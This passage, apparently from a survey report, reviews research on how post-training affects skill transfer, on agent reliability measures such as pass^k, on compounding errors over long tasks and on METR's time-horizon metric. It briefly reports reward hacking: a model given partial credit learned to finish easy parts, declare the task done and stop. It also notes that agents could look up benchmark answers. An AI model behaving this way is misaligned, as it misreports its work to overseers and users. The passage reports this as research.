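Biology allows a detailed test of the difference because researchers can hold back whole diseases or species from training. For *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026), Fesser, Zhang and colleagues trained more than 100 models, mostly with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. In one task, models had to work out how a genetic variant leads to disease through a chain of molecular interactions, and the harder test used interaction networks that were absent from training. The smaller model's accuracy on familiar networks rose from about 68% after one pass through the examples to about 90% after 16. On unfamiliar networks, it peaked at about 73% after two to four passes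 and was back to 68% after 32, so accuracy on familiar networks alone would not have shown that the model was getting worse at new cases.

Fesser and colleagues found that adding reinforcement learning (RL) after fine-tuning raised accuracy on unfamiliar networks by about five points, with most of the improvement coming early. They got the best balance between familiar and unfamiliar cases by fine-tuning briefly, then devoting a larger share of training to RL. The unfamiliar cases came from a field the model had been trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that RL would transfer a skill from biology to law.

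RL does not reliably improve performance on untrained tasks. When Liu and colleagues used it, nearly every untrained score fell. RL can preserve more skills than fine-tuning does and still weaken some. Fine-tuning can also protect skills. When the same researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples from three environments, later training on Sokoban reduced its WebShop score by 11% of its starting value, compared with 56% without the earlier fine-tuning. Sokoban was not among the three environments, and its score became more vulnerable. Training on WebShop lowered the Sokoban score by 36% after the fine-tuning, but had left it almost unchanged without it. The fine-tuning seems to have protected the skills it covered at the expense of those it left out.

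### Variety, quality and the starting model

If early training protects only what it covers, it should cover a wide range of tasks. Yao and colleagues tested this with two sets of about 13,600 examples, one from a narrow range of terminal work and one from a much wider range. Models fine-tuned on either set scored about the same after fine-tuning, but after identical RL, the model trained on the more varied examples was well ahead. A developer who compared the two models only after fine-tuning would have seen no reason to choose the more varied set.

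The effect of the number of tasks is less clear. Fesser and colleagues found that new examples were safer than repeated passes over old ones. Going from 4,000 to 20,000 protein examples doubled the smaller model's score on unfamiliar species from 0.11 to 0.22, out of a maximum of 1, though most of that gain came from the first half of the data. Yao and colleagues, however, improved results by removing tasks. An automatic review found faults, such as tests that accepted wrong solutions, in over 60% of the practice environments in a public collection, and they kept fewer than 30% of the environments. Models with 2 to 27 billion parameters trained on the remaining environments gained more from RL than models trained on the whole collection, by an average of 106% on one outside test and 30% on another.

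Poor transfer can also result from flawed rewards rather than a limit of the model. In an early experiment, Yao and colleagues gave partial credit for passing some of a task's tests. The model learned to finish the easy parts, declare the task complete and stop. Its scores rose on tasks like those in training but fell on outside tests. A model first trained on more varied examples improved on the outside tests under the same rewards, perhaps because it could solve more of the tasks properly and so relied less on the shortcut.

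The strength of the starting model also matters, at least for weaker models. The 8-billion-parameter terminal agent did worst after RL when it had no fine-tuning beforehand. Liu and colleagues' model almost never succeeded on SciWorld, so RL didn't improve it until they had shown it expert demonstrations. Yao and colleagues expect stronger models not to need this preparation because they already have the necessary skills. This agrees with the earlier evidence that RL is better at combining skills than at supplying missing ones. It would also explain why training could transfer to one new field and not another, depending on which skills the model already had there.

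### Habits that carry over

Robinson credits Mercor's training with teaching GLM-4.7 to preserve details, check intermediate results and revise its work when a check fails. These habits would be useful in almost any profession, so legal training could plausibly improve medical work by teaching them.

Yao and colleagues looked for such habits in the records of their terminal agents. They described each attempt by the technical skills it used and by how the agent behaved, such as whether it repeated itself or checked its work before finishing. Given one solved and one unsolved attempt, they could use the description of behaviour to pick out the solved one 74% of the time after RL. With the list of skills they could do so about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. RL barely changed how often each skill appeared, but it changed which skills the agent used on which tasks. In the run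 that trained on two categories, the agent's habits also changed in the six categories it had not practised.

This doesn't show that the habits caused the success. When the researchers rewarded the agent for checking before finishing, it checked more often but its scores didn't improve. Penalising pointless repetition did improve its scores. Successful agents may check more often because they have nearly solved the task and have something worth checking, whereas an agent that checks to earn a reward can run uninformative tests.

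Robinson's explanation therefore needs its own test. Mercor could examine whether the trained model's medical answers improved most where the model had caught an error by checking its work. Until someone does this, the gain in medicine suggests that something useful carried over, but is weaker evidence of what it was.

Liu and colleagues found that having the model reason step by step during RL preserved more of its ability in other environments, though it did not always raise its score in the trained one. Writing out its reasoning lets a model describe an unfamiliar situation before responding to it. Without that step, the model goes straight from description to action and is more likely to learn fixed responses to familiar descriptions.

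### What small models cannot show

Most of these experiments used models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters. Leading models are often far larger, and Zhu and colleagues caution that nobody has shown their method works at that scale. A large model may lose less when it learns something new, because it has more capacity. It may also have less to gain, if it already works carefully and its remaining failures come from missing knowledge. We can't tell from small-model results which effect is bigger.

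Commercial training is also much broader than the experiments that found the most damage. Liu and colleagues trained on one environment at a time to see its effect. A company that sells a general assistant can train its model on shopping, household planning and laboratory work together, and add training on any skill that starts to decline. The losses in Liu and colleagues' table show how narrow training can harm a small model, but not that the same losses occur when a developer trains on hundreds of kinds of task at once.

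But broad training makes transfer harder to observe. Researchers can tell whether a skill has carried over to a new field only if they know the developer didn't train the model in that field, and leading developers don't publish lists of their training environments.

Two of the studies used larger models. Jin and colleagues' model has 124 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token. The other, GLM-4.7, was already competitive with commercial models on GDPval. Both models improved on tasks they weren't trained on, without the broad losses that Liu and colleagues found. However, both reports come from organisations describing their own training methods or data, and neither study systematically varied the number of trained fields to see how far the gains would extend.

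## Whether a model that can do a task does it every time

A model that has acquired a skill, through transfer or direct training, may still be unreliable, succeeding on one attempt and failing on the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Average accuracy is a poor measure of reliability because it can hide this problem.

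### Succeeding on every attempt

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a better measure, pass^k. It is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks, whereas pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, pass^k for that task is p^k. The two measures are equal for a single attempt, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

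Three invented models with the same average accuracy show the difference:

| Success rate per attempt | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 90% | over 99.9% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the last | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first model has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of completing eight attempts in a row. The second is certain to do so on half the tasks and has a 17% chance (0.8^8) on the other half, for an average of 58%. The third can do the fewest tasks but needs the least checking.

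Researchers estimate pass^k by running each task several times and calculating the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. For example, if three of four runs succeed, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%.

τ-bench simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow company policy and make the right changes to a database. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have done some tasks quite dependably and others rarely.

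More recent models show the same pattern on a harder test. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 66.5% of attempts and completing 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, succeeded in 57.4% of attempts but completed only 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times. The gap between the two models was nine points in average success and 30 points in tasks completed every time. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for almost four-fifths of the tasks.

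Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast among 19 models in *APIFlow-Bench*, a test by the software company Postman. The models' scores differed by at most seven points when one success in five attempts was enough, but by 44 points when all five attempts had to succeed.

Running each task once can't show whether a model passes it every time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent based on a Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 in all five. Repeating the tasks changed the average score by no more than 0.03 for any model tested, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others.

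### Reliability and accuracy across model generations

Li and colleagues' results suggest that better models are also more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton reached a less favourable conclusion, partly because they measured something different. They borrowed four aspects of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means getting the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when a task is repeated. Robustness means coping with failed tools, changed data formats and reworded requests. Predictability is how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, and safety covers how often an agent breaks its rules and how much harm follows.

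The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and the airline part of τ-bench, which they cut from 50 tasks to 26 because the rest contained errors. The agents did every task five times, and the researchers also tested them with reworded instructions and with tools that failed 20% of the time. They averaged consistency, robustness and predictability into a score from 0 to 1. They kept safety separate because an average would hide a rare disaster.

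Over those two years accuracy rose steadily, but Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly overall, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently. Recent models broke fewer rules than older ones, and the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

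The study's first edition came out in February 2026, and the final one added newer models. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The Princeton group also closed several ways for agents to look up GAIA's answers, and corrected a formula that had made the first edition's consistency figures too low by scoring every task with mixed results as zero.

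The corrected formula for a task on which a share p of the runs succeed is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

The formula gives 1 for five successes in five runs and also for five failures, 0.36 for four successes, and 0.04 for three. It deliberately separates consistency from accuracy, so a model that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds four times in five drops from 1 to 0.36, although it has become more useful and its pass^k has risen.

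In the tracker's table of results, the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the 0.83 of the top-ranked agent, which is right 74.6% of the time. The weak agent is consistent mainly because it keeps failing. Robustness was also near its maximum for most agents, so it had little room to grow. Some of the slow progress in the overall score therefore comes from how the group built the score. Pass^k is more useful to an employer who wants to know how much work a model gets right every time, and the best models have a clear lead on it.

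A public review of the first edition on PREreview, a site for preprint reviews, questions the equal weights. It also points out that the score may count the same property twice, for example if consistent models tend to be well calibrated.

In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list reasons they could be wrong. Reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, but that doesn't mean its progress is slow, and a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect that to happen, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They also accept that an accurate enough model would be reliable by any definition. But they put the threshold for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it.

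### How errors add up over many steps

Errors add up over the steps of a professional task as they do over a long chain of reasoning. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and never corrects a mistake, the chance of completing t steps is p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to give the number of steps H that a model can complete with a success rate of s:

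H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes the tasks it can complete ten times longer, but on a test of single steps the gain would look like a plateau, which is the illusion in the paper's title. The table also shows that the tasks a model can complete 90% of the time are only about a seventh as long as those it completes half the time.

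The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same from step to step. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But without written reasoning, the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, about half of its runs would have reached 69 turns without a mistake.

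Accuracy per step fell as the work went on. To find the cause, the researchers edited the record of each model's earlier answers. The largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the record contained only correct answers. But the more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the more mistakes the models made, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A likely explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to continue text in the same pattern, and a record full of mistakes most plausibly continues with another mistake.

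Larger models were just as vulnerable, and telling models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem. But Qwen3 models that had learned through RL to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because RL had made them aim for correct results instead of likely text, or because the record left out their earlier reasoning. Written reasoning also let models do far more steps in one go. In 2025 tests requiring a success rate of at least 80%, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120.

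Adding up numbers is much simpler than office work, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. Results from more realistic tests fall both above and below the formula's predictions. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after their first error.

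Wan and colleagues found the opposite when they gave agents chains of up to 20 requests to software services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. Models completed 93% of single requests and 74% of the 20-request chains, excluding chains that no model passed. Chains succeeded 33 percentage points more often than expected if errors were independent. However, few requests depended on earlier ones, and agents could evidently skip some of the work, since the median successful run on the 20-request chains needed only 14 calls.

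Models can also complete more long tasks than the formula predicts because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose a model gets 99.5% of steps right on half its tasks and 90% on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 94.75%, so the formula predicts that it will complete 34% of 20-step tasks. But it completes 90% of the easy ones and 12% of the hard ones, or 51% overall. Longer tasks also aren't always harder. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B completed 39% of long tasks and 50% of very long ones.

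*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that assuming errors are independent is a useful starting point but not an established law. It finds that long runs tend to either go well or go badly off course, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict what triggers the bad ones.

### Erratic and systematic failures

A model can fail a task in the same way every time or in a different way on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

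error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's typical answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around the typical one. If a model chooses the same wrong option in all 30 attempts at a multiple-choice question, its error is entirely bias, but if it chooses a different option nearly every time, most of the error is variance. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

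The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several Qwen3 models on tasks including science questions and software bugs, usually at least 30 times per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more erratic their failures were. This is partly because difficult questions take longer. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the longer attempts were also more erratic, though about as accurate as the shorter ones.

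Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were more systematic than those of smaller models on easy questions but tended to be more erratic on the hardest ones, although this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained their own networks on an artificial task, imitating an optimization program, and found that larger networks reduced bias faster than variance.

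A model with higher error-incoherence isn't necessarily less reliable, because error-incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model's error consists of 30 units from bias and 10 from variance, and a large model's consists of 5 from bias and 10 from variance. Error-incoherence rises from 25% to 67%, while total error falls from 40 units to 15. The large model is better overall, but its remaining mistakes are harder to anticipate.

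Other tests from 2026 show that newer models still have many systematic failures. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each analytical task. In one group of tasks, 11 of the 13 didn't get any task right all three times, and the failures recurred from attempt to attempt. In another group, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equaled its pass@3, so it either succeeded on all three attempts at a task or failed on all three.

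Whether an agent fails a task every time or only sometimes also depends on what goes wrong around it. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), researchers caused up to 60% of calls to software services to fail or stall at random. This hardly changed how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts (pass@3), but sharply reduced how often they succeeded all three times (pass^3). *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that added hazards to tasks models could otherwise do. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 93% of the original tasks in one attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous versions even when the best of four attempts counted. All 13 models that made four attempts failed more tasks on every attempt than on only some attempts. The results probably differ because Claw-Eval's faults changed at random between attempts, so trying again could help.

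### What training does to reliability

RL raises the share of a model's attempts that succeed, which improves reliability even if the model learns nothing new. Suppose training lifts the success rate on a task from 60% to 95%. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds (pass@8) was already 99.9% and can hardly rise, but the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) goes from 2% to 66%. Whether RL creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more dependable matters less to a business that would be satisfied with the existing abilities if they were dependable.

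The narrowing that lowers pass@k after long training also makes a model more consistent. If training favours a correct approach, the model becomes consistently right, but if it favours a wrong one, the model loses its occasional successes and fails consistently. Repeated attempts then agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

Fine-tuning on examples can leave a large gap between average and repeated success. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model given only fine-tuning completed 81.6% of attempts at simulated shop tasks, but its pass^4, the share of tasks completed on all four attempts, was 56.1%. Li and colleagues report that agents trained with RL in simulated offices became competitive with leading models on the researchers' own test. This suggests that developers can train models for dependable office work when they have built a simulation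 of it, but it is weak evidence of reliability on other work.

Rabanser and colleagues found that models trained to reason are generally more reliable than other models, though their reliability improves less than their accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. The researchers recommend that developers train for consistency directly. They note that models' confidence has become more realistic, possibly because developers already train for that, but developers don't disclose enough to confirm it.

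Some common rewards discourage realistic confidence. If a correct answer earns +1 and anything else −1, answering "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong guess, so guessing is never worse. Tests can create the same incentive. Wan and colleagues record separately when an agent stops and reports that it is stuck, but their ranking still counts this as a failure.

### Finding the mistakes

An unreliable model would be much easier to use if it indicated which answers were likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish two relevant skills. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. It discriminates well if its confidence is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

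Suppose a model processes 100 insurance claims and gets 80 right. If it reports 80% confidence on every claim, it is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk still has to read all 100 to find the 20 errors. A second model reports 95% confidence on 80 claims and gets 76 of them right, and reports 20% on the other 20 and gets 4 right. It is equally accurate and well calibrated, but the clerk can find 16 of the 20 errors by reading only 20 claims.

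Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination has improved only on τ-bench, and on GAIA it has stagnated or got worse. Discrimination is the probability that a model was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In Princeton University's table, the most accurate agent, at 80.0%, has a discrimination score of 0.54, and no agent scores above 0.75. These figures depend on asking the agent to rate its confidence after it has finished. Methods that inspect a model's internal calculations might do better, but users of commercial models usually can't apply them.

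Another option is to run the model several times and take the most common answer. If three independent attempts are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time and the wrong attempts agree, the majority is right only 35% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to their number and left bias unchanged. Voting helped only slightly in Sinha and colleagues' adding task, and it is impractical when an action can't be undone, such as a payment to the wrong account.

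A second model can review the first model's work. If the first model gets 10% of cases wrong and the reviewer catches 90% of those errors, only 1% of cases are still wrong. This works only if the reviewer doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first model, and Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models get larger. A reviewer that runs a program's tests or looks up the original record has information that the first model may not have used, so it can catch errors that a reviewer who only rereads the text would miss.

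A human reviewer brings different knowledge but has to check the right part of the run. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended cleanly after the agent had made changes the software accepted, so someone who read only the closing message could easily have missed the failure. In Wan and colleagues' chains, 77% of the failing runs left the system in the correct state and went wrong only in the final answer, so checking the answer would catch most of the failures in those chains.

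Human review has made unreliable models useful in some jobs. Rabanser and colleagues credit it with the wide adoption of coding assistants, and say that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a good assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. How much time a model saves depends on how long its work takes to check. A programmer can often test a suggestion in seconds. But if a lawyer needs three hours to verify a memo that would take four hours to write, a model that gets nine memos in ten right saves less than an hour per memo on average, because the lawyer has to check all ten and redo the wrong one.

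## How long a task models can finish

An employer deciding which tasks to give a model also needs to know how its chance of success changes with the length of the task. If a model completed nearly every ten-minute task but only one in five ten-hour tasks, its average score would depend mostly on how many tasks of each length the test contained. METR's time horizon avoids this problem. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

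### How METR measures it

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started with 170 tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Choosing the shell script from a list of four file names takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

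The researchers then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human attempts.

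Next, each model attempted each task about eight times, using a harness that let it act as an agent. Some tasks gave partial credit, which the researchers converted to a pass or a fail by comparing it with what people had achieved. Finally, they fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are constants fitted to the model's results. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic curve again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

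Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. On that curve, it would complete about a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the model spends on it. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR also counts work as a single task only if it is coherent. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks because many people could share them out. A long debugging job is harder to divide, because each repair may reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

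### Growth since 2019

The figure for GPT-2 in this table comes from Kwa and colleagues, and the others are METR results that Lee reports:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

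Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizons in the table doubled about every 4.7 months (143 days).

Forecasts depend on how fast the horizon doubles. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings beyond Opus 4.6's horizon. Models would reach that length in spring 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in spring 2027 if it doubles every four.

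To see what had improved, Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this in two. But o1 gave up too early in 16, twice as many as GPT-4, though o1's failures came from harder tasks. Because o1 repeated failed actions less often, better recovery from mistakes seems to be one reason that horizons have grown.

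More training may not be the only cause of these gains. METR chooses a suitable harness for each model, so the horizon measures the model and harness together. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent gain probably came from tools such as code interpreters and from better harnesses. If he is right, the record is still strong evidence that AI systems' performance on these tasks hasn't leveled off, but weaker evidence about what further training adds.

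The latest points on METR's chart are the least certain. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little evidence of where the model's ability ended, so the confidence interval for its estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein stressed that such estimates are "extremely noisy". When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

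Kwa and colleagues trust the trend across models more than their estimate of how long a task any single model can finish. If the test tasks happen to be easy for their length, every model's estimate rises together, which affects the trend less. This reasoning is weaker for the newest model, because there may be too few hard tasks to test it properly. Error in its estimate can then make progress appear to speed up or slow down when it hasn't.

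### The update of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on work that could speed up AI research. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, METR added tasks that it expects to take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at programming.

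In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing a good test requires choosing a question worth asking and noticing how a model could pass without having the ability being tested. Developers can't easily reward such choices automatically, so the results fit the view that RL has improved verifiable work more than judgement. But the results come from few tasks, and they show how good the models are, not how fast they are improving. A result of "none useful" could also hide progress, because both years would score zero if last year's designs were hopeless and this year's were nearly good enough.

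Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers who studied agents' reliability, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Two weeks earlier, METR had published a heavily redacted assessment concluding that development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as before, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That conclusion makes open-ended tasks especially important, because research involves choosing what to test as well as running the tests.

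METR has also tried measuring open-ended work in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget. METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

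METR estimated that people now need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% gain in speed. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 of human work would yield a gain of about 4%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

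METR considers the estimate of human costs very uncertain, and the contest is a single project that people had already optimized heavily. Still, a program can time a training run exactly, so a lack of checkable results can't explain the agents' weakness here. Two of the most active contestants told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. An agent on such a project has to come up with ideas and decide which to pursue, even though the final scoring is automatic.

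### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't address reliability. METR also publishes horizons for an 80% success rate. In the original study, these were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple explanation for the gap. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life:

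chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

If the constant error rate from the previous section applies per minute instead of per step, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The horizon for any success rate s is h × ln(s) / ln(0.5), where h is the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it.

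Ord found that this curve fits the original results about as well as the one Kwa and colleagues used, although it has one constant instead of two. He calls the evidence suggestive because he compared the curves by eye. If the curve is right, long tasks mostly consist of many parts that must all succeed, and agents are poor at recovering when one fails.

The best models of 2025 moved away from Ord's ratio. The GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's results, and the Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. All three rows use METR's original tasks, on which GPT-5 had a shorter horizon than on the enlarged set.

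| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

Opus 4.5 did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than Ord's model predicts. That model assumes a constant failure rate, which would have given Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, compared with 27 minutes on METR's curve. For 27-minute tasks, the constant rate predicts 94% success, while METR's curve gives 80%. For 16-hour tasks, it predicts 10%, while METR's curve gives 33%.

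One possible reason is that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it proceeds, perhaps because it notices and repairs its mistakes. Another, which Ord also raises, is that some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. For example, suppose an agent always fails 16% of tasks, however short, and has a constant chance of failing per minute on the rest. Its 80% horizon would be 0.094 times its 50% horizon, almost exactly the ratio for Opus 4.5.

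METR's results for GPT-5 support the second explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that could tell these groups apart could confidently give GPT-5 some quite long tasks, even though its 80% horizon is 25 minutes.

People also do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In the original study, they completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the pattern may come from combining results from people of different ability.

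In the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold and the 80% horizon less than twofold. The 50% horizon doubled about every four months and the 80% horizon about every eleven, which looks like the slow progress in reliability that the Princeton group reported. But this comparison uses only two models, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 is uncertain. Its upper limit was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. If the true 50% horizon was only two hours, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was an unremarkable 0.23. METR expects the trends at different success rates to remain similar, as they were over the six years of the original study.

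The choice of curve matters even more at 99% reliability. Ord's formula gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's gives about seven seconds from the same results. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

### Tasks tidier than real work

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are so unrealistic. He points out that Kwa and colleagues themselves admit several differences from real work. The agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and is seldom penalised much for a mistake. Automatic scoring also leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements, and makes the tasks similar to those developers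 use for reinforcement learning.

Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on them, and the study found no sign of a plateau specific to messier tasks. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so these results don't cover judgement tasks. METR also reports that agents do substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole instead of running tests on it.

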